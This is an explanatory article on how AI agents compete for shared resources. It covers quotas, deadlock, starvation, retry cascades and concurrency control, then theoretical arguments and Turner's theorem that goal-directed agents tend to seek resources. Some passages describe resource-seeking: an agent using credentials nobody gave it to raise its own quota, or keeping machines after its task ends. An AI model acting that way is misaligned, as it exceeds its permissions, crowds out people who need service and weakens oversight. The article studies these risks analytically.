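# Competition for Shared Resources among AI Agents: Deadlock, Starvation and Capacity Reserved for People

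## What agents share and how sharing fails

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a goal and the record of what has happened so far, chooses an action, calls a tool to carry it out (a web search, a shell command, a payment), reads the result and repeats, without a person approving each step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer sets the path in advance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, used more concrete criteria. A system had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools and have write access to a computer.

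Agents use limited resources that they often share with other agents and with people. When demand exceeds supply, agents can block one another, deny one another access, or use up what people need to get service and supervise the agents.

### What an agent draws on

Every turn of the loop uses time on accelerators (the specialised chips that run the model), memory to hold the text the model is working from, and bandwidth to move that text. Providers ration access through quotas on requests or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). All of this costs money. Where a person checks the agent's output, the agent also uses that person's attention.

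Agents that use the same account share its spending limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page sets a cap of $500 a month for organisations on the lowest standard tier. An organisation that reaches the cap loses access until the first day of the next month unless it obtains a higher limit, and retrying requests does not help. One agent that uses up the cap by the 10th can therefore cut off every other user of the account for about three weeks.

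By contrast, a processor, a block of memory or a lock (a marker that gives one program exclusive use of a file or record) can be reused once its user releases it. Problems arise when a user holds it for too long.

A rate limit caps the requests or tokens that can be used in a given time, and the allowance renews. Anthropic refills each organisation's allowance continuously, so a user who has exhausted it gets some back within moments. A shortage caused by a spike in demand therefore passes quickly. Otherwise it lasts as long as demand exceeds the refill rate, and whoever calls just after the allowance runs out is refused. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one a second, so requests sent in a burst can be refused even when the minute's total is well under the limit.

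A reviewer's attention also renews, at so many hours a day, but no error message appears when it runs out. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to help double merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. By the end of the study, in April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created by AI" label, and each reviewer handled roughly twice as many as before. The review queues stayed open, but more of the human reviews became approvals without comment, and automated review overtook human review in coverage. Reverted changes and later fixes did not rise, so the study found thinner review but no measured loss of quality, at one company that was unusually keen on AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension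 Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found something similar in leading open-source AI projects: as the output of code grew, human review comments per line fell, though comments per line are a rough measure of attention.

### Human channels

A human channel is a path through which people get service or supervise agents. Customers get service through chat sessions and support lines, and people supervise agents through review queues and commands that stop an agent.

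Both sorts may run on the same resource that the agents are using. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large services, gives the example of a server with no free threads (the workers that handle requests), whose health check can fail because it also needs a thread. A stop command can fail in the same way if it has to wait behind the agents' requests. Lost supervision is easier to miss than lost service, which customers tend to complain about, as the uncommented approvals suggest.

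### Five terms for trouble

Contention occurs when total demand for a shared resource exceeds what can be served at once. When a video call and a large backup compete for the same home connection, both slow down. Contention is common, and a queue usually resolves it. The remaining terms describe cases where it stays unresolved.

In a deadlock, each member of a group waits for something another member holds, so none can proceed. Suppose one banking program locks account A and then tries to lock account B, while another has locked B and is trying to lock A. Both will wait indefinitely unless something forces one of them to release its lock.

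In a livelock, the parties keep reacting to one another but none makes progress. If both banking programs release their lock when blocked and try again after exactly one second, they will retry at the same moment and block each other again. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes livelock in warehouses, where robots perform one avoidance manoeuvre after another without making progress. A livelock is harder to spot than a deadlock because the machines are still active.

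Starvation occurs when one user waits indefinitely for a resource while others continue to get it. A printer that always takes the shortest job first will never print a 200-page document if shorter jobs keep arriving. The printer works at full speed the whole time, so its average figures look excellent.

A starvation cascade is a chain in which a user that runs short of a resource retries, holds on to what it has or fails, and so deprives others, who may then do the same. Google's guidance gives an example with retries. A server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. The callers resend those a second later on top of the new traffic, so 10,200 arrive and 200 fail, then 300, and so on. If the server crashes under the load, its traffic moves to its neighbours, and they may crash as well. Recovery can require cutting the load far below the level that caused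 the crash. In a related example, a service that ran well at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000 does not recover at 9,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy, the load must drop to about 1,000.

### How agents differ from ordinary programs

None of these failures needs AI, and engineers have dealt with them for decades. Agents change the problem in three respects.

Agents' demand is hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. When a model repeated a problem, its largest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Human ratings of difficulty predicted token use poorly. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an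 hour. The correlation between the models' own forecasts and their actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated its use.

Part of the reason is that an agent's later requests do not exist until its earlier tool calls have returned, and each new call reads the accumulated text again. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of this rereading. If one stretch of work lengthens the context by *g* tokens and *n* calls follow, those calls consume an extra *n* × *g* tokens in total. A tool result of 5,000 tokens followed by twenty calls thus adds 100,000 tokens of input. The paper's forecasting method beat the best rival by about 28% on average once it could update after completed calls, but did slightly worse than the best rival before a run started. The information that improves the forecast therefore arrives too late for an operator who has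 to decide before the run how much to set aside.

Copies of one model also tend to reason alike, so they make the same demand at the same moment. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of a GPT model chose repeatedly between two identical roads. A trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and close to 100 on a road that nearly everyone chose. When the agents knew only their own past travel times, they moved as a herd. In one run, 29 of them were on the slower road. All 29 switched in the next round while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) recounts the general result from earlier work on such games that similar reasoning makes choices correlated, and the resource swings between over-use and under-use.

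Ezaki and colleagues then told the agents each day which road had been less crowded, which brought the average trip to 64 minutes. When they added a one-sentence warning that other drivers might also switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the road that had been more crowded, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any one of those agents could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of people who read the same warning averaged about 62 minutes, perhaps because some habitually followed the tip while others avoided it. The size of the effect depends on the model. Claude and Gemini models shifted in the same direction but lost only about 3 and 5 minutes, and the GPT model did not crowd onto one road when it could reason before answering. The prompts also asked every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the second-guessing.

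The people did better than the agents when they shared the roads. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, because the people learned to take the road the agents left empty. People who share a single quota with agents have no such alternative, so they have little reason to expect the same advantage.

The same similarity between agents can cause deadlock when they compete for locks instead of roads. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) seats five agents round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two forks to eat. If every agent follows the same rule and takes its left fork at the same time, nobody eats. Across five models, between 25% and 90% of episodes ended in deadlock when the agents acted simultaneously, compared with 13% for players that moved at random. With 20 to 30 episodes per model, the 25%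 is not distinguishable from the random players' rate. Agents from different companies may also be similar in this way, because nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index are built on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

Some agents can change the system that allocates resources. An ordinary program takes the share that a scheduler gives it, but an agent with write access to a computer and a choice of tools may be able to change the scheduler's settings. Anthropic, for instance, lets customers divide their organisation's allowance among workspaces and set those limits through a programming interface. An agent holding a credential with that permission could in principle raise its own workspace's share, up to the organisation's limit. An instruction in the prompt to use no more than a certain amount is therefore weaker than a hard limit, which is a cap (the most a user may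 consume) or a reservation (an amount guaranteed to a user) enforced by a mechanism the agent cannot change.

### Crowding, overreach and policy

To a person whose request has just failed, the cause is invisible, and three quite different causes produce the same refusal.

The agents may simply have crowded the person out. In Ezaki and colleagues' game, no agent had a reason to keep others off a road, and all of them followed the rules. Alternatively, an agent may have engaged in resource-seeking, which means acquiring or keeping resources beyond what its assigned task and permissions allow. For example, it may have used a credential that nobody gave it for the task, or kept machines running after the job was done. A large bill is not evidence of resource-seeking, because the cost of legitimate work varies widely.

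Or someone may have decided to put the agents first. The company that He and colleagues studied bought AI tools without token limits and set a target for output, and these decisions led to the load on reviewers. Providers also sell priority, as Anthropic does with a tier that has its own capacity. Operators can instead put people first. Google's guidance mentions dropping background synchronisation when requests exceed capacity, to keep serving interactive users. Better scheduling can relieve crowding and tighter permissions can stop an agent that oversteps, but neither will change a deliberate decision by management.

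### A pool of 100 calls

In an invented example, an organisation is allowed 100 calls a minute to a model. Six agents, all copies of that model, share this pool and normally make 60 calls a minute between them. They all act for one principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent and all its sub-agents work. The human staff of a support desk use the same pool and need 20 calls a minute to answer customers. Normal demand is 80 calls a minute, which leaves 20 spare.

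Admission control is the decision to accept, queue or refuse a request before it consumes anything. The pool uses the simplest kind, accepting calls in order of arrival until the allowance is gone and refusing the rest. Nobody has set aside 20 calls for the desk. Real limits are larger, from 1,000 to 13,000 requests a minute on Anthropic's standard tiers, but the arrangement is realistic. Anthropic applies its limits to the whole organisation, so agents and a support desk on one account share them. It describes these limits as "maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums".

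### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish how a shared pool might fail and under what conditions, but not how often real agents meet those conditions. Controlled experiments like DPBench vary one thing at a time, so they can identify causes, though in settings far simpler than a working company. An incident in a laboratory shows that a behaviour is possible, often under unusual permissions, but not how common it is. Records from deployed services provide full-scale measurements, such as the shares of tokens that go to agents and to people, but seldom show why anyone got less than they needed. Tests of limits and schedulers measure how well these remedies work on the loads the testers chose.

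## Theory: how deadlock, starvation and cascades arise

Most of this theory dates from the 1960s and 1970s, when many programs began to share one expensive computer. It deals with who holds which resources and who is waiting for whom, so much of it applies to agents unchanged. The parts that require each user to declare in advance how much it will need apply poorly.

### The four conditions for deadlock

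Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to exist:

1. Mutual exclusion: only one party at a time can use a given resource.
2. Hold and wait: parties keep what they have while they wait for more.
3. No preemption: nobody can take a resource from its holder until the holder has finished with it.
4. Circular wait: the waiting parties form a ring, in which each holds something that the next one wants.

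Their example from outside computing is four cars at the corners of a square, each needing the space that the car ahead occupies. Two cars cannot share a space, no driver can give up a space before reaching the next one, nobody tows the cars away, and the four form a ring. Such a ring proves there is a deadlock if only one unit of each resource exists. With several interchangeable units, deadlock is possible but not certain, because someone outside the ring may release a unit that someone in it can use.

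People can be part of a deadlock. Suppose an agent locks a customer's record, drafts a refund and keeps the lock while it waits for a reviewer's approval. If the reviewer has to open the record before approving the refund, both will wait indefinitely. A deadlock can also occur without locks. Suppose a server has room for ten running agents, and ten orchestrators (agents that hand parts of a job to sub-agents) start on it together. Each takes one place and waits for a sub-agent that has nowhere to run.

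The pool of 100 calls a minute cannot deadlock by itself, because each call uses up part of the allowance rather than holding it, and the allowance refills regardless of who is waiting. The risk to the support desk from this pool is starvation or a cascade.

### Dining philosophers

The five-fork table in DPBench comes from the dining philosophers problem, the standard illustration of deadlock, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised. The philosophers get stuck when each has picked up the left fork and is waiting for the right one. Breaking any one of the four conditions for deadlock prevents this.

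Mutual exclusion disappears when there is enough of a resource for every agent to have its own. For example, agents that edit the same file can each work on a private copy, though somebody then has to merge the copies. Coffman and colleagues pointed out that designers cannot remove this condition everywhere, because programs can share a file safely only while none of them is changing it.

If each philosopher must take both forks together or neither, hold and wait cannot occur. However, a program that requests everything at the start may leave some resources unused for long periods. The rule is also hard for agents to follow, because they often learn what they need only from the results of earlier tool calls.

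Preemption can be a rule that a philosopher who cannot get the second fork must put the first one down. This works well for a processor, whose state the system can easily save and restore, but less well for an agent if the interruption destroys half-finished work. If all five philosophers keep putting their forks down and trying again at the same time, the result is a livelock.

The remaining method, resource ordering, prevents a circular wait. The forks are numbered from 1 to 5, and each philosopher must take the lower-numbered of their two forks first. The philosopher between forks 5 and 1 must therefore compete with a neighbour for fork 1 instead of taking fork 5 first. This method always works because whoever holds the highest-numbered fork in use can eat and then release both forks. If that fork is the philosopher's second, he or she already has both. If it is the first, the other fork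 has a higher number, so nobody is holding it and the philosopher can take it.

IBM used this method in its OS/360 operating system, which acquired storage, devices and data for each step of a job in a fixed order. Deadlocks remained possible because programs could also take locks through separate instructions, which did not enforce the order. Prompting agents to acquire resources in a consistent order has the same weakness. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the protection from such prompts as "limited and brittle guarantees".

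Numbering the forks also breaks the symmetry between the philosophers. If five identical philosophers follow the same rule, never act at random and always move at the same moment, they will be in the same position after every step. If one ever ate, all five would be eating at once, which is impossible with five forks. So no shared rule can work unless something sets the philosophers apart, such as numbered forks, a random delay before each attempt, or a waiter who lets only four sit down at a time. (With four diners and five forks, at least one diner can always get two.) Copies of one language model are close to this case. Their output has some randomness, but the deadlocks in DPBench suggest that it is often not enough to prevent deadlock.

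### The banker's algorithm

Resource ordering is awkward for an agent that discovers halfway through a task that it needs something early in the order. The banker's algorithm, also Dijkstra's, lets users request resources in any order, but each user must declare a maximum claim at the start. The algorithm works like a banker who has promised credit to several customers and checks, before each payment, that the remaining cash will still allow all of them to finish their projects and repay.

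Suppose an operator has 10 sandboxes (isolated machines in which agents run code) and three agents that share them:

| Agent | Holds | Maximum claim | May still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The agents hold 8 sandboxes, so 2 are free. C needs at most 2 more, so it can finish and return its 4. B can then take 3 of those, finish and leave 6 free, which is enough for A. The state is safe because there is at least one order in which every agent can finish.

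Now B asks for one more sandbox. Two are free, but if B gets one, only 1 is left and the agents may still need 4, 2 and 2 more. None of them would be guaranteed to finish, so the state would be unsafe and B must wait. If C asked instead, it could have the sandbox, because it would then need at most 1 more and 1 would still be free.

An unsafe state does not always lead to deadlock. B might never use its full claim, or A might return a sandbox early, and then everyone would finish. The algorithm therefore sometimes makes users wait even when granting the request would have done no harm. Coffman and colleagues described this drawback in a version by A. N. Habermann, which needs only the maximum claims. But its check is fairly quick, with a running time proportional to the square of the number of tasks.

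The method suits agents poorly because they rarely know their maximum claim. The models that Bai and colleagues tested were poor at forecasting their own token use and always underestimated it, and there is little reason to expect better forecasts of sandboxes or locks. Even a small error can break the guarantee. If C turns out to need 5 sandboxes instead of 4, the agents in the table may still need 4, 3 and 3 more while only 2 are free, so the starting state was already unsafe.

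To be safe, operators could declare a very high maximum for every agent, but that removes the benefit of sharing. If all three agents declare a maximum of 10, the algorithm will let only one of them hold any sandboxes at a time. If A and B each held even one, neither could be sure of getting 10 until the other had finished.

The algorithm also depends on finished users returning what they held, but an agent that has spent $200 of a monthly budget cannot return it. All the agents sharing a budget are therefore certain to finish only if their maximum claims add up to no more than the budget, which amounts to a separate reservation for each agent.

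An operator who does not know what agents will claim can instead let deadlocks happen, look for rings of waiting agents and stop one agent in each ring. Coffman and colleagues suggested choosing which one to stop based on what would be lost, taking into account how long it had been running. Yang and colleagues point out that stopping an agent may discard minutes of reasoning and cannot undo an email it has already sent. A lease, which is a lock that expires after a set time, limits the wait without a search for rings.

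### Starvation, ageing and priority inversion

A system can be free of deadlock and still starve some of its users. A philosopher who must pick up both forks at once could wait forever if the neighbours take turns eating so that one fork or the other is always in use.

Fixed priorities have the same effect. Suppose the operator of the 100-call pool queues calls instead of refusing them, and always serves the support desk first, then agents working for customers, then an agent that writes background reports. Whenever the desk and the customer agents together need 100 calls a minute, the report agent gets none, and it may wait all day while the pool runs at full capacity.

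The usual solution to starvation is ageing, which raises a request's priority the longer it waits. Suppose a desk call enters the queue at priority 10 and a report call at priority 1, and every call gains one point per minute of waiting. After nine minutes the report call has the same priority as a new desk call, and desk calls that arrive later cannot overtake it. Only a limited number of calls can get ahead of it, so it is eventually served.

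Ageing adds no capacity, however. If demand stays above 100 calls a minute, the backlog of agents' calls grows, more of them gain priority over new desk calls, and people wait behind agents again. To keep the desk first even in a long overload, an operator could reserve capacity for it and apply ageing only among the agents.

Priorities can also fail when urgent work depends on low-priority work. In a priority inversion, a high-priority task waits for a lock that a low-priority task holds, while medium-priority tasks keep the low-priority task from running. NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander had this problem in July 1997, soon after it landed. A low-priority task that gathered weather data shared a lock with the high-priority task that managed the spacecraft's data bus, the channel between its computer and its instruments. Sometimes medium-priority tasks took over the processor while the weather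 task held the lock. The bus task then missed its deadline, and a safety check reset the whole computer.

Engineers reproduced the fault on a duplicate system on Earth and sent up a change that switched on priority inheritance. Under this rule, a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The weather task could then run ahead of the medium-priority tasks until it released the lock.

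In the pool, the report agent might lock a customer's record that the support desk needs, then fail to get the one call it needs to finish because the customer agents are using all the calls the desk leaves. Priority inheritance would let it make that call. But the pool's scheduler would need information on who holds the lock and who is waiting for it, and separate systems often manage locks and call quotas. Even with inheritance, the desk would have to wait for the report agent to finish, which may take minutes if the agent reasons between its actions.

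### How retries turn a surge into a cascade

A pool without priorities can still shut people out if failed calls are retried. Suppose a one-minute surge raises the invented organisation's usual 80 calls to 150. The pool serves 100 and refuses 50.

Suppose also that each failed call returns as two calls in the next minute. The agent sends its call again, and the orchestrator, which has received no result, restarts the same step and so sends the call a second time. If *f* calls fail in one minute, the next minute brings 80 + 2*f* attempts. The pool serves 100 of them, so the number of failures in that minute is

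*f*′ = 80 + 2*f* − 100 = 2*f* − 20,

or zero if this is negative. When *f* is exactly 20, the next minute also has 20 failures. Below 20 the failures die away and above 20 they grow. The surge caused 50, so the overload continues to grow after the surge has ended.

If only one layer retries, each failed call returns once, and *f*′ = *f* − 20. The 20 calls a minute that the pool has to spare then gradually absorb the backlog. The table compares the two cases, with the chance that a person who tries once gets through:

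| Minute | Attempts if each failure returns as two | Chance for one try | Attempts if each failure returns as one | Chance for one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 67% | 150 | 67% |
| 2 | 180 | 56% | 130 | 77% |
| 3 | 240 | 42% | 110 | 91% |
| 4 | 360 | 28% | 90 | 100% |

More generally, if capacity is *C*, fresh load is *L* and each failure returns as *r* calls, the tipping point is (*C* − *L*)/(*r* − 1) failures. Raising the fresh load to 90 would halve the tipping point from 20 failures to 10, as would adding a third layer that retries. When a pool runs close to capacity, a small surge is enough to push it past the tipping point.

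Waiting makes recovery harder. If the operator stops all new work after the second minute, the 80 failed calls return as 160, of which 60 fail, then 20 fail in the next round, and the pool recovers. After the third minute, stopping new work is no longer enough. The 140 failed calls return as 280, of which 180 fail, so the operator has to discard retries.

These figures assume that every failed call returns a minute later and that no caller gives up, whereas a maximum number of retries per call would limit the growth. They also assume that refusing a call uses none of the pool's capacity, though a real server does some work to reject a request. Fresh load stays at 80, but an agent waiting for an answer usually makes no new calls, so the growth would probably be slower with real agents. Finally, every attempt has an equal chance of success, which may overstate people's chances, since a program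 can retry within milliseconds of a refill.

The calculation also doubles the desk's own failed calls. If the desk makes 20 calls a minute and never retries those that fail, and the surge comes entirely from agents, the chance of getting through still falls from 67% to 60%, then 51%, then 39%. Not retrying slows the cascade but doesn't stop it, and the staff miss the extra chances that agents get by retrying.

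### Metastable failures

Engineers call an overload that outlasts its cause a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) proposed a common framework for cases previously called retry storms, death spirals and other names. A system that handles its normal load may still be vulnerable to a temporary trigger, which can set off a feedback loop that keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. In the pool, the surge is the trigger and the doubled retries are the loop. The pool still serves 100 calls every minute, but some are duplicates of calls that have already succeeded, so a dashboard would show full use while the pool did less useful work.

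Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, welcomed the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, noting that people in control systems, health care and operations research knew such problems well (Brooker 2021).

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. They include at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers had to shed load to recover from more than half. None of the incidents involved AI agents, and the figures do not show how often overloads in general turn metastable, because companies publish reports mainly on severe incidents and some reports were vague enough that the researchers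 had to use their judgement.

Huang and colleagues also derived a load below which a metastable failure cannot occur. It equals normal capacity divided by the greatest amplification the system can produce, counting both extra load and lost capacity. If each call may be retried at most twice, load can at most triple, so the 100-call pool is certain to recover only when its normal load is below about 33 calls a minute. For a load of 80 to be safe by this formula, there would have to be fewer than one retry for every four fresh calls, which would keep total attempts under 100. A retry budget, which caps retries as a share of traffic, is meant to enforce this kind of limit.

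With no cap on retries, the formula leaves no safe load. This matches the version of the pool in which failures double, where a large enough surge would prevent recovery at any level of normal load. The version in which each failure returns as a single request has no cap either, yet it recovers from any surge. The formula gives a sufficient condition for safety, so a system above the limit may still recover. Spare capacity costs money, which gives operators a reason to exceed the limit. In one of the paper's examples, a database that can handle 300 requests a second supports 3,000 with a cache (a store of recent answers) that handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, all 3,000 requests a second go to the database.

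Later work tries to predict which systems are vulnerable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, arrival rates and retry policies allow a retry storm. Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, proposes a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine queueing theory with simulators and emulated services, so that an engineer can refine a model step by step until it predicts the conditions for failure. With agents, an engineer would also have to estimate how demand responds to refusals, and this response may change when a customer switches to a new AI model.

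*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) found that when failures were correlated, a standard retry policy reduced the share of successful requests to 41.5%, compared with 55.4% without retries. Limiting retries to a budget kept the success rate close to the level without retries and still dealt with brief faults. The study also searched 200 open-source Python projects and detected retry code in 11.5% of them, but a check for missed cases put the true share near 41%. An operator who adds an orchestrator to existing software may therefore be adding a second layer of retries without knowing it.

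### Coordination failures as concurrency problems

Locks, rings and safe states belong to concurrency control, the part of computer science concerned with keeping simultaneous work correct. Yang and colleagues argue in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that many failures researchers attribute to poor coordination or communication between agents are really concurrency-control problems.

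Their claim covers agents that read and change the same data. In one example, an agent reads a code file and starts writing a module that uses one of the file's functions, while another agent renames that function. Each has done its job correctly, but the program no longer runs. In another example, two agents read the same version of a file and change different parts of it, and whichever saves last erases the other's work. Databases have long protected against both errors. Agents make them more likely because a model may reason for seconds or minutes between reading and writing, while a tool call often takes milliseconds.

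The most persuasive evidence comes from a system called CAID, because that comparison changed how the agents shared their workspace. Coding agents scored 63.3% with isolated copies of the code and checks before merging, and 55.5% in a shared workspace. A single agent scored 57.2%, so the extra agents brought no benefit without isolation. The position paper also attributes 67.1% of the failures in a benchmark named Silo-Bench to concurrency. In more than half of these, agents submitted an answer too early, which the paper attributes to the lack of a barrier (a point where every agent waits until all have arrived). A barrier might well have helped, but the agents may equally have misjudged what information they needed. Silo-Bench also appears to share authors with the position paper. The paper's diagnosis is plausible for shared files but much less certain for coordination failures in general.

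One objection is that better models will make such machinery unnecessary. *Position: Stop Hardcoding Multi-Agent Workflows That General Agents Will Outgrow*, also from ICML, argues that fixed roles and routing suit one generation of models and hold back the next. Yang and colleagues, who address the general objection rather than this paper, reply that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the models are, and that negotiating in natural language wastes computation. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A fixed division of labour may well become outdated as models improve, but a better model does not remove the need to protect a file from simultaneous changes or enlarge a quota of 100 calls.

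The main gap in the paper's account of concurrency is capacity. The paper mentions deadlock only as a drawback of locking and does not discuss starvation. Its strongest standard of correctness, serialisability, requires the result to match what the agents would have produced working one at a time in some order. A schedule can meet that standard even if the support desk waits all afternoon. Agents that never touch the same file can also exhaust a shared quota.

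Some remedies for conflicting changes increase the load on shared capacity. The paper describes optimistic control, in which agents work without locks and redo their work if a conflict appears, and warns that this can work poorly when conflicts are frequent. When agents share a quota, the repeated work adds to the retries.

*CoAgent* (2026) reduces the waste by telling an agent when another agent's change may affect its work, so that it can repair only the affected actions. In tests on ten workloads with conflicts, its correctness was within 5% of that achieved by running the agents one at a time. It was 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens, so the agents used tokens about 1.6 times as quickly while they ran. This works well for someone with quota to spare, but it could cause refusals for people who share a limit on tokens per minute.

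Concurrency control also ignores the agents' purposes. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) criticise current systems for neglecting the social side of agency, which older research on multi-agent systems treated as fundamental. If two agents working for different principals both request the last sandbox, a lock can determine which gets it first but not which ought to have it. A lock also doesn't show whether its holder needs the resource, so an agent can reserve fifty machines and use only three while following every rule of concurrency control.

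## Theory: why a goal-directed agent might seek resources

An agent might reserve fifty machines for a job that needs three because of a bug or a badly worded instruction. Some philosophers and computer scientists suspect a more general cause. They argue that extra resources help with almost any goal, so an agent that is good at pursuing goals will tend to acquire them whatever its goal is. Here, having a goal means only that the agent picks actions by how far it expects them to bring about some result, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

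### The argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) made an early version of this argument. It argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro defined drives as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he was describing default behavior, which designers may be able to change.

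Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the reasoning into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no restriction on what its final goal (one that it pursues for its own sake) can be. For example, a very capable system might have calculating digits of pi as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals, including acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent that writes reports and an agent that tests software have different goals, but both can do more with more computing time.

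For resources, the full argument needs four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by how much they advance its final goal.
2. For a wide range of final goals, having more resources would advance the goal.
3. By the standard of that same goal, getting the extra resources costs less than they add.
4. Nothing else the agent values, and no limit outside it, rules this out.

The conclusion is that agents with very different final goals are likely to acquire more resources than they were given.

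In his one-sentence statement of the argument, Bostrom goes straight from the second premise to the conclusion. He separately discusses the effort and expense of acquiring resources, which he expected to fall steeply for a superintelligence with mature technology. He accepted that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may often find it not worthwhile. Today's agents can build very little for themselves, but an extra call to a shared pool may take them no effort or expense. Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth premises.

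The conclusion is that agents have an instrumental reason to seek resources, not that they want them for their own sake. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims, and nobody would say they have a drive to do so. An agent with only an instrumental reason to hold machines will give them up once they stop helping, whereas one that valued machines intrinsically would keep them even if its task suffered. An operator can therefore remove an instrumental reason by changing prices or making machines easier to get back. The term "resource-seeking" covers both kinds of agent, because it is defined by what the agent did and what its task and permissions allowed.

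### Why one more attempt always helps

Suppose an agent has to fix a software fault. Each attempt independently has a 0.1 chance of success, and the agent launches all its attempts at once. With *n* attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 88% | 1.4 points |
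| 40 | 98.5% | 0.16 points |

Each extra attempt raises the chance of success by less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. If the operator scores the agent only on success and doesn't penalize attempts, the agent does better with 41 attempts than with 40, and better still with 400.

Charging for each attempt gives the agent a reason to stop. Suppose a success is worth $100 and each attempt costs $1. The *n*th attempt adds 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ to the chance of success, so the 22nd is worth $1.09 and the 23rd only $0.98. The agent should therefore launch 22 attempts, which give it a 90% chance of success. At $2 an attempt, it should launch 16, for an 81% chance.

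Prices work less well if the agent makes its attempts one at a time and stops when one succeeds. Even after 30 failures, the next attempt has a 0.1 chance of earning $100. That makes it worth $10 on average, so a price of $1 never gives the agent a reason to give up. The agent will give up only if the failures make it doubt that success is possible. If it initially saw an even chance that the fault had no fix, it should stop after 21 failures. A cap limits the number of attempts regardless of what the agent believes.

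Other users can lose much more than the agent gains. The invented pool of 100 calls a minute has 20 to spare at normal demand. If an agent launches 20 extra attempts in a minute, at one call each, they all fit. If it launches 40, demand rises to 120 and the pool rejects 20 calls, probably including some from the support desk. The second 20 attempts improve the agent's chance by at most 11 percentage points. An efficient price per call would be near zero when the pool has room and would rise as it fills.

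Real attempts are rarely independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The fortieth attempt therefore usually adds even less than in the table, but it still adds something unless all the attempts are bound to fail together.

### What Turner's theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of Omohundro and Bostrom's verbal arguments into mathematics. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model consists of states, and actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this step's. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most discounted reward possible.

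In this small invented example, an agent decides whether to release a machine or keep it:

```
            release
   Start ------------> Released ------> A
     |
     |      keep
     +---------------> Ready ----+----> B
                                 |
                                 +----> C
```

A, B and C are final outcomes, so the agent stays in whichever one it reaches. Releasing the machine leaves only A available, while keeping it leaves a choice between B and C.

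Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state as the average value the agent can attain from it, taken over a whole distribution of reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\* is the value of the optimal policy starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

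Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. From Released, the agent can only go to A, whose average reward is 1/2, so the POWER of Released is 1/2. From Ready, it can pick the higher of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. With three outcomes to choose from, the average would be 3/4.

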